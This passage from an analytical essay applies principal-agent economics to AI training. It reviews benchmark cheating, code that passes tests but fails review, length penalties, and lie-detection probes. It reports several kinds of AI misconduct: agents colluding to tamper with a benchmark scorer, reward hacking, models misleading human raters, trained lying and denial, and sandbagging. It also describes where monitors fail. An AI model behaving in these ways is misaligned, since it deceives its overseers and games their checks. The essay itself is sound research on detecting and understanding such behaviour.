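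Another gap in their model is that the agent has no reason to degrade the evaluation. When the evaluation stops covering a quality, that quality's effective weight falls because the reward no longer adds to it. In the earlier example with two equally valuable qualities, λ = 0.5 and a budget of 1, the agent's objective is worth about 1.12 when the evaluation covers the first quality and 0.71 when it covers neither. Degrading the evaluation would therefore leave the agent worse off even if it required no resources. The conjectures need a different payoff, in which a confused evaluator gives high scores to bad work.

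Suppose an agent divides its budget B between honest work e and manipulation m, and its score is √e + k·m. With k = 0.25, it does only honest work until the budget reaches 4 and spends everything beyond that on manipulation. This produces the threshold but not the trap, because honest work stays at 4 units. To produce the trap, manipulation has to become more effective as the agent improves. If k is B/16, the threshold is still 4, but an agent with a budget of 8 does only 1 unit of honest work, and the value to the principal, √e, falls from 2 at the threshold to 1. If manipulation also has diminishing returns, so that the score is √e + √m, there is no threshold, because the agent manipulates at every budget.

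Kleinberg and Raghavan's student has no such threshold either. Studying and cheating raise the same scores, so the returns to both diminish together, and a larger budget doesn't change which one raises the scores more per unit of effort. Whether a capable AI model behaves more like the student or Wang and Huang's agent depends on whether it improves faster at manipulation than at honest work.

The Gray Swan results count against the idea that capability alone leads to manipulation, because two of the strongest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are among those that cheat least. AISI also found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. *ImpossibleBench* found more cheating in stronger models, but it tested an earlier generation and only on impossible tasks. Some evidence does support the conjecture. METR's *Brief independent investigation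 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately had communicated and run joint projects to fool or tamper with a benchmark's scorer.

Comparing released models can't test the conjecture, because Wang and Huang hold the agent's objective fixed while its budget grows, and developers change both. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%, but the drop may reflect better training rather than an inability to cheat. In addition, Gray Swan counts cheating that its evaluators can recognize, whereas the Campbell regime consists of work that evaluators misjudge. A more direct test would give one model increasing amounts of computation, without further training, and have experts check its work in detail. If the conjecture is right, the evaluator's scores should exceed the experts' judgments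 by a wider margin as the computation increases.

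## Whether work graded on results loses the qualities nobody grades

A model can pass its tests without cheating and still produce work that nobody wants to use. A program can check whether code gives the right results, but it can't easily check whether another developer can read or extend it. If multitask theory applies to AI, training on such checks should make the unchecked qualities worse. Software projects are a good place to look for this effect because experienced developers already review new code before accepting it.

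### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared automated tests with human review. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of its runs. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand and found that none of them, including the four that had passed the tests, could be accepted into the project without substantial further work.

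| Problem found in review | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or substandard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the original task took. If getting the function right left the agent less able to attend to documentation and style, the passing solutions should have had more problems in those areas than the rest, but they had about as many. However, the comparison includes only four passing solutions, and their tasks may have been easier in every respect, including documentation and style.

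In March 2026 METR published a larger comparison, this time using maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, as reviewers. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) for three open-source projects. The pull requests were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores solutions by automated tests. They came from five models released in 2024 and 2025, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each one.

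The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. The adjusted approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate, while the unadjusted rate was 35 points below, so nearly a third of the raw gap reflects how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were with everyone's code.

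Some of the remaining gap comes from faults that the tests were meant to catch but missed. The maintainers rejected some pull requests because they didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the project. Multitask theory concerns the other rejections, which were for faults the tests didn't grade: wordy code, bad style or disregard of the project's standards.

If the theory applies, we would also expect the gap between test scores and approval to grow as developers train models harder on tests. METR found that approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. A reanalysis on the blog Entropic Thoughts found that a constant approval rate fitted the later models better than steady growth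 did. Even if that is right, approval only stopped improving while test scores rose, and did not fall.

The reasons for rejection also changed from model to model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, approval hardly rose, but many more attempts passed the tests and were rejected only for code quality. Between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, most of the improvement was in code quality.

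METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't do acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after comments. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The models are also old. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found signs that newer models speed software developers up, while those of early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down.

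### Four explanations of a quality gap

Neither study shows that training on tests made anything worse. Poor documentation in a working program could have four explanations, and the expected effect of more training on test results depends on the explanation.

| Explanation | What happened to the documentation | Effect of more training on test results |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrificed | The model documented its code well until it learned to pass tests | Documentation gets worse |
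| Never taught | The model never learned to document code well | No change |
| Impossible to infer | The model could do it, but nobody told it what the project expects | No change, but clear instructions help at once |
| Stricter standard | The documentation is ordinary, and the reviewer demands more than the tests do | No change, and human work fails the review too |

A loss in ungraded quality is multitask distortion only if that quality was sacrificed for better graded results. The maintainers also rejected 32% of the human-written changes, which shows that part of METR's gap comes from their stricter standard.

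A strict standard can also make competent work look poor. *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from Surge AI, which sells training data, gives AI agents 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files of client records. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 passes 9.2%. To pass, an agent has to earn 95% of the points on a list of criteria. Suppose the list had 20 equally weighted criteria and an agent met each one 85% of the time, independently of the others. It could miss only one, so it would pass about 18% of the time. There is also no automated score for the same assignments, so we can't tell from the results whether tax work has a gap like the one in software.

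Missing instructions don't fully explain why models' code falls short of maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and the criteria for accepting a solution, and every prompt includes the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. Claude Opus 4.8, the top-scoring model in June 2026, scored 51.8% on the whole set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Those criteria include correctness, so a low score may have little to do with ungraded qualities.

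One FrontierCode task shows how much a maintainer can expect without writing it down. The task was to add a function that prints warnings. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and the ordinary error output for the rest. The user would see the same text either way, but the maintainer rejected this because a later change to the function could send the two parts of the message to different places.

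Asking for good code in general terms doesn't help much either. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and retested some of the methods. With a single attempt per task, instructions to write high-quality code increased the number of problems that automated analyzers found and left the code about as complex as before. But a general request doesn't give a model a project's specific rules, so this result doesn't rule out that the models lacked information they needed.

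### Whether anyone can build on the code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, measured maintainability by whether a later change to the code worked, which doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste. They removed the contents of certain functions from real projects, had an AI agent write them again, and kept only the versions that passed the project's existing tests. The same agent then had to make a further change, once starting from its own version and once from the original human version.

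The agents did worse with AI-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. They did better in three and equally well in one. The average drop was about 4 points for fixing bugs and 8 for reorganizing code.

Differences in how the code handled bad input and errors predicted which changes would fail, while the usual measures of the first version's complexity and length did not. For example, an agent's function might return an empty value where the human version would have raised an error. When only one of the two starting points led to success, such differences nearly doubled the odds that it was the human-written one. Reviewers can easily miss these differences, and the original tests did not detect them either.

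The study used the same tests for both versions, so a stricter standard for AI can't explain the result. Missing information might explain it, because the tests for the later change came from a project that contained the human version and may depend on details the agent had no way of knowing. The study also compares AI with people rather than with an earlier version of the same model, so it can't show whether training destroyed a quality or the model never had it.

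The damage may accumulate. Kadam describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most runs the code became wordier and its structure deteriorated. Telling the agents to write good code improved the initial code, but it then deteriorated just as fast.

### The same model before and after training

Researchers could test whether a quality was sacrificed by saving a copy of a model, training the original on outcomes alone, and giving both versions the same tasks. Reviewers would then judge the ungraded qualities without knowing which version produced which work. If the quality falls, it was either sacrificed or lost to drift, and training a third copy with an added reward for that quality would help researchers tell which.

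The reviewers should compare only tasks that both versions of the model solve. Suppose the original model solves 20 easy tasks and documents 60% of its solutions well. The trained model documents the same share of those well, and also solves 30 hard tasks, where it documents 40% of its solutions well. The overall share of well-documented solutions falls from 60% to 48%, although documentation on the easy tasks has not become worse.

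In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran part of this comparison with speed as the ungraded quality. They trained Qwen3-32B on programming tasks and rewarded only correct results. On 306 new tasks, the trained model wrote 153 correct programs, up from 34 before training. The number of programs that were both correct and faster than a simple baseline rose almost fourfold, from 25 to 97, even though the training never rewarded speed.

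But the share of correct programs that were no faster than the baseline also rose, from 26% to 37%. This is weak evidence of distortion, because there were only 34 correct programs before training and the difference could easily be chance. The trained model also solved more tasks, perhaps including some that are harder to speed up.

Jing and colleagues trained another copy with a reward for speed and partial credit for programs that failed. It got 55% of the tasks right, compared with 50% for the copy trained only on correctness, and only 15% of its correct programs were slow. So the model could learn to write fast programs without losing correctness, which suggests that training on correctness had simply not taught it to do so. However, when they removed the partial credit, the copy trained for speed got only 40% right. The two goals may therefore conflict to some extent, though each result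 comes from a single training run.

The clearest case of a decline is in the legibility of mathematics solutions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school problems and rewarded only correct solutions. They then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right. People reliably judged solutions from before the training, but were slower and less accurate with later ones. The model had begun to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

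Here the same model started with the quality and then lost it, so the loss can't be explained by the quality being untaught or impossible to infer. The reviewers had the same task throughout, so the standard didn't change either. The time limit exaggerates the problem somewhat, since a longer solution is harder to check in 45 seconds even if every step is clear, but length alone doesn't make a solution unintelligible.

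Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. People could judge its solutions as easily as those from before training, and it became much better at mathematics, but not as good as the model trained only for correctness. They call this gap in accuracy a "legibility tax". It looks like displacement, but the same model was also learning to write wrong solutions that would fool the checker. This may explain some of the gap, by making the model less accurate when it was supposed to write correct ones.

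Training on human approval can also make errors harder for reviewers to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested a model on question answering and programming before and after such training. People approved of the trained model's answers more often, but the answers were no more correct, and people accepted wrong ones more often.

Rewarding speed can displace other qualities. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), models trained to write fast programs began to leave out parts that other software may need in order to call the program. Those parts take time to run, and the grader accepted programs without them, so removing them raised the reward. This is almost exactly the multitask distortion that economic theory describes, but it involves no dislike of work. According to the paper, the loss is avoidable. It attributes the problem partly to the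 lack of instruction-following examples in earlier training and suggests training on them again.

### Ungraded qualities that improved

Kadam also compared 13 current models and found that the more capable ones write more maintainable and more secure code. Even so, on a benchmark of realistic changes to existing projects, the leading agents wrote code that worked but was insecure in about four tasks out of ten.

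In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), AI agents wrote new versions of standard software utilities that failed less often than the release-quality human versions. A programmer directed the agents through design, coding and testing, so that process may have caught many of the failures. The result still shows that AI-written code can be better than good human code in ways that a benchmark's tests don't cover.

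Comparisons between released models can't show that these qualities improved without a reward, because companies rarely disclose everything they reward. But Kadam found no similar improvement in the programs' speed. A computer can measure speed far more easily than maintainability, so if companies rewarded whatever is easiest to measure, speed should have been among the first qualities to improve.

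## Whether running costs give deployed models a real cost of effort

Running a model takes computation, so reading another file or testing a program again takes somebody's time and money. Whether this acts like a worker's cost of effort depends on who bears it and whose behavior it changes.

| Situation | Who bears the cost | What responds to it |
|---|---|---|
| A provider pays for each token | The provider | Its choice of model and token limit |
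| Training penalizes long answers | Nobody (the penalty is a number in the training calculation) | The model's habits |
| A run has a fixed token limit | The user, who loses whatever doesn't fit | The model's plan, if it knows the limit and can plan for it |

### A provider that pays for tokens

In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Nanda Kishore Sreenivas and Kate Larson work out how much computation a paid provider will use. The customer sees the quality of the work but not which model the provider ran or how many tokens it used. Quality rises with the number of tokens, x, and gradually levels off:

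quality = M(1 − e^(−kx))

M is the best quality the model can reach, and k measures how quickly it gets there. The provider receives a share α of the value of the work and pays c for each token, so its profit is α·M(1 − e^(−kx)) − c·x. It stops when one more token costs as much as it earns, which happens at

x* = (1/k)·ln(αMk/c)

Suppose M is 80, k is 0.001 and c is 0.02, with quality and cost in the same units.

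| Provider's share | Tokens used | Quality | Left for the customer | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,386 | 60 | 0 | 32.3 |
| 0.75 | 1,099 | 53.3 | 13.3 | 18.0 |
| 0.5 | 693 | 40 | 20 | 6.1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The customer does best by offering the provider a half share, even though ordinary moral hazard then leads the provider to use half as many tokens as it would with a full share. If the provider can also choose between two models, it may use the cheaper one until its share passes a threshold. Paying by the token creates a different problem, because the provider then profits from needlessly long output.

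To see whether real models fit the curve, Sreenivas and Larson ran six small open-weight models on 2,962 mathematics problems and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. They counted how many questions each model answered correctly within each token limit. Once they adjusted for the tokens a model uses before it can give any answer, the fitted curves explained at least 98% of the variation. The token costs were less realistic, because Sreenivas and Larson chose them themselves, mostly at levels where the theory predicted a switch between models.

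They then had a simple learning algorithm play the provider for 2,000 rounds. In each round it received a random share, chose a model and one of 21 token limits, and learned from its profit on 16 questions. Its switching points were typically within 10% to 15% of the predicted ones. With two Llama models on mathematics, for example, it switched to the larger one at a share of 0.41, compared with a predicted 0.37. Another algorithm, playing the customer against this trained provider, settled on a share close to the theoretical best.

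In these experiments, whoever pays for the tokens does the optimizing. The language models answered questions as they normally would, and an answer that ran past the limit scored zero. They did not know what a token cost and had no way to economize. When Sreenivas and Larson replaced the learning algorithm with larger language models and told them to maximize profit, the larger models usually moved to the better model as their share rose, but all three spent fewer tokens than was profitable. So a language model can imitate a cost-conscious provider, though not very accurately, when its instructions include the provider's costs.

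Anthropic faced a similar choice in 2026. It lowered the default reasoning effort of its programming agent, Claude Code, from high to medium on March 4, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts. High effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen, and it used up customers' allowances. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users complained that the agent had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

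Some users thought that the agent had begun to skip preparation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes an analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD, which found that Claude had gone from reading several files before making a change to editing almost immediately. This would be a good example of neglecting an ungraded step if the new default had caused it, but the analysis dates the shift from late February, before the default changed. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Anthropic had hidden part of the model's reasoning and had not reduced it. Whichever account is right, the company chose the default, and the model did not decide how much computation to save.

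### A penalty on length during training

Developers can also include the running cost in the reward. A common rule, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) analyzes, gives a correct answer 1 minus a small penalty for each token and a wrong answer 0. Simple versions of this rule often make models less accurate, partly because a penalty that suits easy problems may not suit hard ones.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, minus a penalty of 0.0001 per token, and a wrong answer earns 0. On a hard problem, a model succeeds in 90% of its attempts when it uses 8,000 tokens and in 30% when it uses 1,000. A correct long answer earns 0.2 and a correct short one 0.9, so the average reward is 0.18 for long attempts and 0.27 for short ones. Training then favors short attempts, though they fail far more often. Without the penalty, the averages would be 0.9 for long attempts and 0.3 for short ones.

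Much of the research on length penalties is meant to avoid this outcome. A survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes penalties that are milder on long answers and penalties that vary with the model's accuracy. Another method trains the model to match a length stated in the prompt, so a user can adjust the amount of reasoning later. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a model could lose 90% of its reasoning and still get the right answer, although its thinking sometimes disappeared altogether.

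A length penalty may have effects elsewhere that accuracy on the training task does not reveal. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Luc Feron and a colleague trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 2,400 mathematics problems. A correct answer of average length earned a reward of 0.8, with more for shorter answers and less for longer ones, but never less than 0.6, so any correct answer earned more than a wrong one. Accuracy on a recent mathematics competition held steady, but the researchers tested the model on each problem only once at each stage of training and could have missed a small loss.

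The model then had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one misspelled word. Before training with the penalty, it usually recited the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had considered the text a paragraph at a time and reported no errors. With 100 attempts for each version, the difference is moderately strong evidence that the training lowered accuracy. When prompted to go step by step, the trained model returned to its original method, so it could still check each word.

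Their other example was a programming task in which the model had to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. After a stronger penalty, the model often moved the function correctly and then stopped before copying the rest. When Feron and the colleague rearranged the code so that a later part also needed editing, the model's performance recovered completely. The model had left out the copying and kept the changes that required thought, so the omission was not just careless work on a part that mattered less.

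These shortcuts resemble the behavior of a worker who bears a cost for each minute of effort. A length penalty limits and directs the model's work, as effort cost does in the theory. But the model kept economizing on tokens in the spelling test, where no penalty applied, even though its training had involved only mathematics. The penalty had trained the model to be brief by default, and a few words in the prompt could override that default.

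It is harder to say whether length penalties make models check their work less. Feron and a colleague measured how often the model wrote "wait", a common sign that it is about to reconsider. The rate per token fell during training, so the decline wasn't only due to shorter answers. But reconsidering isn't always useful. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) finds that models reflect more on harder problems, but that their wrong answers contain excessive reflection. Its method therefore penalizes reflection directly, by an amount that depends on the problem's difficulty.

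Shorter reasoning can also be easier to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts length, repetition and backtracking against a model, because long-winded reasoning is harder for weaker models to oversee and tires human readers. By that standard, the decline in "wait" is an improvement. Reasoning can also be illegible without a length penalty. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found nonsensical phrases and random words in the reasoning of several models trained on outcomes, including DeepSeek's R1, whose final answers were coherent.

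Feron and a colleague even found that reasoning became more honest in one respect. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward one answer. Among cases where the hint changed the model's choice, stronger length penalties made the reasoning more likely to include an admission of relying on the hint. This increase appeared in three small models and was larger than shorter reasoning alone would predict. The researchers have no convincing explanation for it. An earlier paper had reported the opposite, but it counted any mention of the hint, including statements that the model would ignore it.

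A length penalty can also correct a flawed measure. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without one wrote increasingly long answers to get higher scores from its grader, while its reasoning stayed about the same length. With the penalty, the reasoning and the answers both grew at a reasonable rate, and the answers stayed shorter. The grader gave length too much weight, and the penalty offset part of that excess.

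### A fixed token limit

A price per token and a fixed limit have different effects when there are two tasks. Suppose the provider in the first example does two tasks with the same values of M, k and c, and receives a share of 0.5 for each. It uses 693 tokens on each task. If its share for the first task rises to 1, it uses 1,386 tokens on that task and still uses 693 on the second. Each token costs the same however many the provider has already used, so work on one task doesn't raise the cost of work on the other (C12 is zero in Holmstrom and Milgrom's notation).

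If the two tasks together are limited to 1,386 tokens, raising the share for the first task moves the best division from 693 tokens each to 1,040 and 347, and the quality of the second task falls from 40 to about 23. The tasks now compete because of the limit, as in Wang and Huang's model with a fixed budget, whereas the price alone did not make them compete. A running cost is therefore enough to produce shirking, but raising the share for one task harms the other only if there is also a cap on total tokens.

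This calculation assumes that whoever divides the tokens knows the limit and plans for it. If a model has no information about the limit, it loses whatever comes last, which may be the answer itself. In Sreenivas and Larson's data, two models built for reasoning needed about 1,000 tokens on a mathematics problem to get any answers right. With a limit of 800 tokens, they would still produce plenty of reasoning but score nothing, because the limit would cut off the graded answer first.

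When people design the steps in advance, a tight token limit can leave no room for verification. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) compared a single attempt at each question with a longer procedure that planned, looked up evidence, tried several answers and checked them before submitting one. Over 1,000 cases, the single attempt did better at a limit of 1,000 tokens and the longer procedure did better at 1,500. At the lower limit, skipping the check was the right decision even for someone who cared only about correct answers. An economist wouldn't call that multitask distortion, because the checking had no value beyond improving the answer.

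Limits on ungraded text can also damage graded work. In April 2026 Anthropic instructed Claude Code to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final response unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss in performance, but broader tests later found that the instruction lowered performance by 3% on one evaluation, and the company withdrew it. Some of the text between steps apparently helped the model work out what to do, since cutting it should have helped or made no difference if it had merely competed with programming for tokens.

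An unrelated bug in the same product gives some idea of what happens when a model loses part of its context, the text it can take into account at once. After a session had been idle for an hour, the program began deleting all but the latest block of the model's reasoning at every turn. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The bug deleted reasoning regardless of whether it was useful or would help earn a reward.

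None of these cases directly tests the theory's prediction. To do that, researchers would need to tell a model its token limit, grade only part of the job, and record which steps the model skipped as they lowered the limit. They would also need a version in which every part counted equally toward the grade, since the model might skip the same steps just because they are long.

### Costs stated in the prompt

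Developers can also tell a model that an action is costly. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a game in which two agents each face a decision with a hidden unsafe option. Only the other agent can find out which option is unsafe, and to do so it must pay a fee and give up a task of its own worth 0.35 points.

In one version, the model's partner was scripted so that the team succeeded if and only if the model helped. Success was worth 1 point in total, of which the model received a share α, so the model gained by helping only if α was greater than 0.35 plus the fee. With a fee of 0.10, a model with a share of 0.4 would lose 0.05 points by helping, though the two agents together would gain 0.55.

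Some models followed this rule closely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was 0.05 below the threshold and always helped when it was 0.05 above. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra was almost as exact. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of decisions where helping lost it points, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. Both Claude models had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and their explanations sometimes included the loss and gave the other agent's safety as the priority.

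That generosity depended on the setting. In the full game, where both agents made their own choices, Malenfant found that Fable 5 helped 55.6% of the time with no fee and 5.6% of the time with a fee of 0.15. A developer can't assume a model will treat a stated cost the same way in two similar situations.

The points existed only in the prompt, so the experiment shows only that some models behave as if effort were costly when the objective they are given includes a cost. They may just be following instructions, and the experiment doesn't show that they would otherwise avoid using tokens.

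Malenfant also had models revise their own instructions to raise the game's overall score, which included the fee for helping. With these revisions, the team success of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22% to 100%, while its rate of investigation fell from 51% of opportunities to 0.3%. The unsafe option always looked the most attractive, so the model chose the second most attractive without checking. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. Here optimization did eliminate a costly step that mattered only for the result, and the score didn't reveal the problem until the pattern changed.

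*Incentive-Responsive Agents*, by Jipu Su, proposes managing a long-lived AI agent somewhat like an employee, by making its computing budget, permissions and bonuses depend on verified results. Su tested the idea in a simulation and, separately, on real language models, and the two tests support different conclusions.

In the simulation, average effort on a scale from 0 to 1 was almost zero under a fixed prompt and 0.556 under the full scheme. Value produced per unit of cost rose from 7.09 to 16.67. But Su programmed the simulated agent to weigh rewards against a cost of effort. He also gave it an extra motive to work under the full scheme only. That motive alone would lead it to choose an effort of 0.3, so more than half of the measured effort was built in. The simulation can show how the parts of such a scheme fit together, but not that a language model has a cost of effort.

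The real experiment had 240 runs on 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and answering questions about documents. In half of the runs, Su told the model in the prompt that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. With a small model and one attempt per task, the success rate was 90% without this message and 87% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Su then sent the more valuable tasks to a better model with a larger token budget, and had a program check every answer and allow one retry after a failure. The success rate rose to 100% with or without the message, at more than four times the cost.

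All of the improvement came from 15 scheduling tasks, because the small model had already solved everything else. Su changed the model, the budget and the checking together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The improvement also doesn't suggest that the small model had been holding back effort, since a more capable model would do better anyway.

Su's models showed no response to a promised bonus, while several of Malenfant's responded precisely to a stated fee. These results may be compatible. In Malenfant's game, the points determined which action was better, so a model had to change its choice to follow them. Su's bonus rewarded the correct answer, which the task already required, so a model that was doing its best had nothing to change. A worker who had been saving effort could have tried harder. But so few tasks were left to improve that the experiment could have missed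 a modest response.

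## Whether developers can see what the model does

Developers can examine an AI model much more closely than employers can examine a worker they suspect of holding back effort, because employers usually see only the results. Developers can log every command an agent runs, repeat a task with one detail changed, read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and record the numbers inside the network as it works. They can also inspect the grader, as Wang and Huang propose. Multitask problems arise because the principal can't observe effort on every task, so a developer who could see everything might seem to avoid them.

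### What an extra signal is worth

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied how a principal benefits from having more information about an agent's action. If the principal can observe the action itself, a contract that penalizes any action other than the desired one removes the incentive problem. Full observation is usually impossible or too expensive, so the principal has to decide which imperfect signals to use. Under Holmstrom's informativeness principle, pay should depend on any signal that gives information about the agent's action beyond what the result already shows. Even a very noisy signal has some value if it meets this condition and costs nothing to collect and use.

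In his notation, x is the result, y is the signal and a is the action. The signal is worthless only if the joint probability of x and y can be written as

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y)·h(x; a)

The action then appears only in h, which doesn't contain the signal y, so someone who already knows the result learns nothing more about the action from y.

In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's care affects how long a machine runs, but the machine can also stop because of a part he doesn't maintain. Suppose careful work makes his parts last 12 months on average, and the machine stops after six. If one of his parts failed, that counts against him. If the other part failed, his own had run for six months without trouble, which is mild evidence of good work. The best contract therefore pays him more when the other part failed, even though the machine ran for six months either way.

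In Holmstrom's model, the signal helps because the agent is risk-averse and would otherwise have pay that depended more on luck. A model in training bears no risk, but an extra signal can still help if it covers a quality that the reward omits. In the worked example with g = 0.5, the principal could achieve a surplus of at most about 10.17 by paying for one task. With a usable measure of the other task, the principal could pay the full value of both, and the surplus would rise to 10.67.

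Signals usually cost something, and Holmstrom notes that a principal can save money by investigating only after a bad result. This suits shirking, which tends to produce bad results. Reward hacking produces good ones, so a developer looking for it should examine the high scores. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* points out another limit: the original proof compares only neighboring levels of effort. Switching from solving a problem to cheating on it, as a model might, isn't that kind of small adjustment.

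### What complete records leave out

A developer with full logs can see almost every action a model takes. When Claude Opus 4.8 sent one warning through two different output channels, all of the code was there to read, but the tests didn't check for this. In Holmstrom's model, a principal who sees the action also knows which action would have been best. A developer, though, can have a complete record of what an agent did and still not know how good it was, which is closer to the problem of flawed measures that Baker described.

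A complete record may also fail to show why a model acted as it did. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) studied this by running the same cases many times with and without one fact. Suppose a model makes the right diagnosis in 50 of 100 attempts when the case notes give the patient's sex, and in 40 of 100 when they don't. At least 10 of the 50 correct answers, or 20%, then depended on that fact.

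On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of a model's correct answers, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The model's written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. These figures cover only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning first, so the reasoning can't have been a justification for an answer the model had already reached.

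Developers can rerun a model with one fact changed, which is an advantage over employers, who cannot rerun a worker's day. But the reruns show only how often the fact affects the answers. In the example, nobody can tell which 10 of the 50 answers depended on the patient's sex, and a developer investigating a single incident needs to know whether that answer was one of them.

### Reading a model's activations

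As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from these numbers whether, for example, the model is contradicting what it otherwise treats as true. Probes use far less computation than a second language model that reads the whole transcript.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the best results so far in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 153,000 labeled transcripts and tested them on agents instructed to carry out a secret task alongside the user's. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful step above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The best probe reached 98.7% on one set of scenarios, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The probes were still improving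 when the training data ran out.

Probes can also catch lies that no reader could find in the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. A model that wasn't steering customers could truthfully write the same denial. The researchers' probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest ones.

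Even at those rates, about two in three alarms would be false if 100 of 10,000 answers were lies, because the detector would catch 94 of the lies and also flag 198 honest answers. Other probes do much worse when false alarms have to be rare. When set to flag 2% of harmless turns, one in *AgentDecept* (2026) caught only 56.8% of the runs in which an agent falsified something, despite an AUROC of 0.979. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. An agent may take dozens of turns in a run, and each is another chance for a false alarm.

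How well lie detection works also depends on how the model came to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared models that lied because a prompt told them to with 13 models trained to conceal something, such as a habit of inventing citations. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so chance is 0.5. For detectors based on activations or output probabilities, the median was 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning stated the hidden belief. They also found a calibration error in an influential earlier experiment. Correcting it reduced the detection rate at 1% false alarms from at least 96% to 73.2%.

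Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probes' AUROC was above 90% for five models but only 63% for a model trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics. The probes worked about as well as asking each model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie.

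For reward hacking, the evidence comes from small models. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on varying amounts of reward hacking. Their detector's F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. They scored the detector against GPT-4o's judgments of the outputs, so these figures measure agreement with another model.

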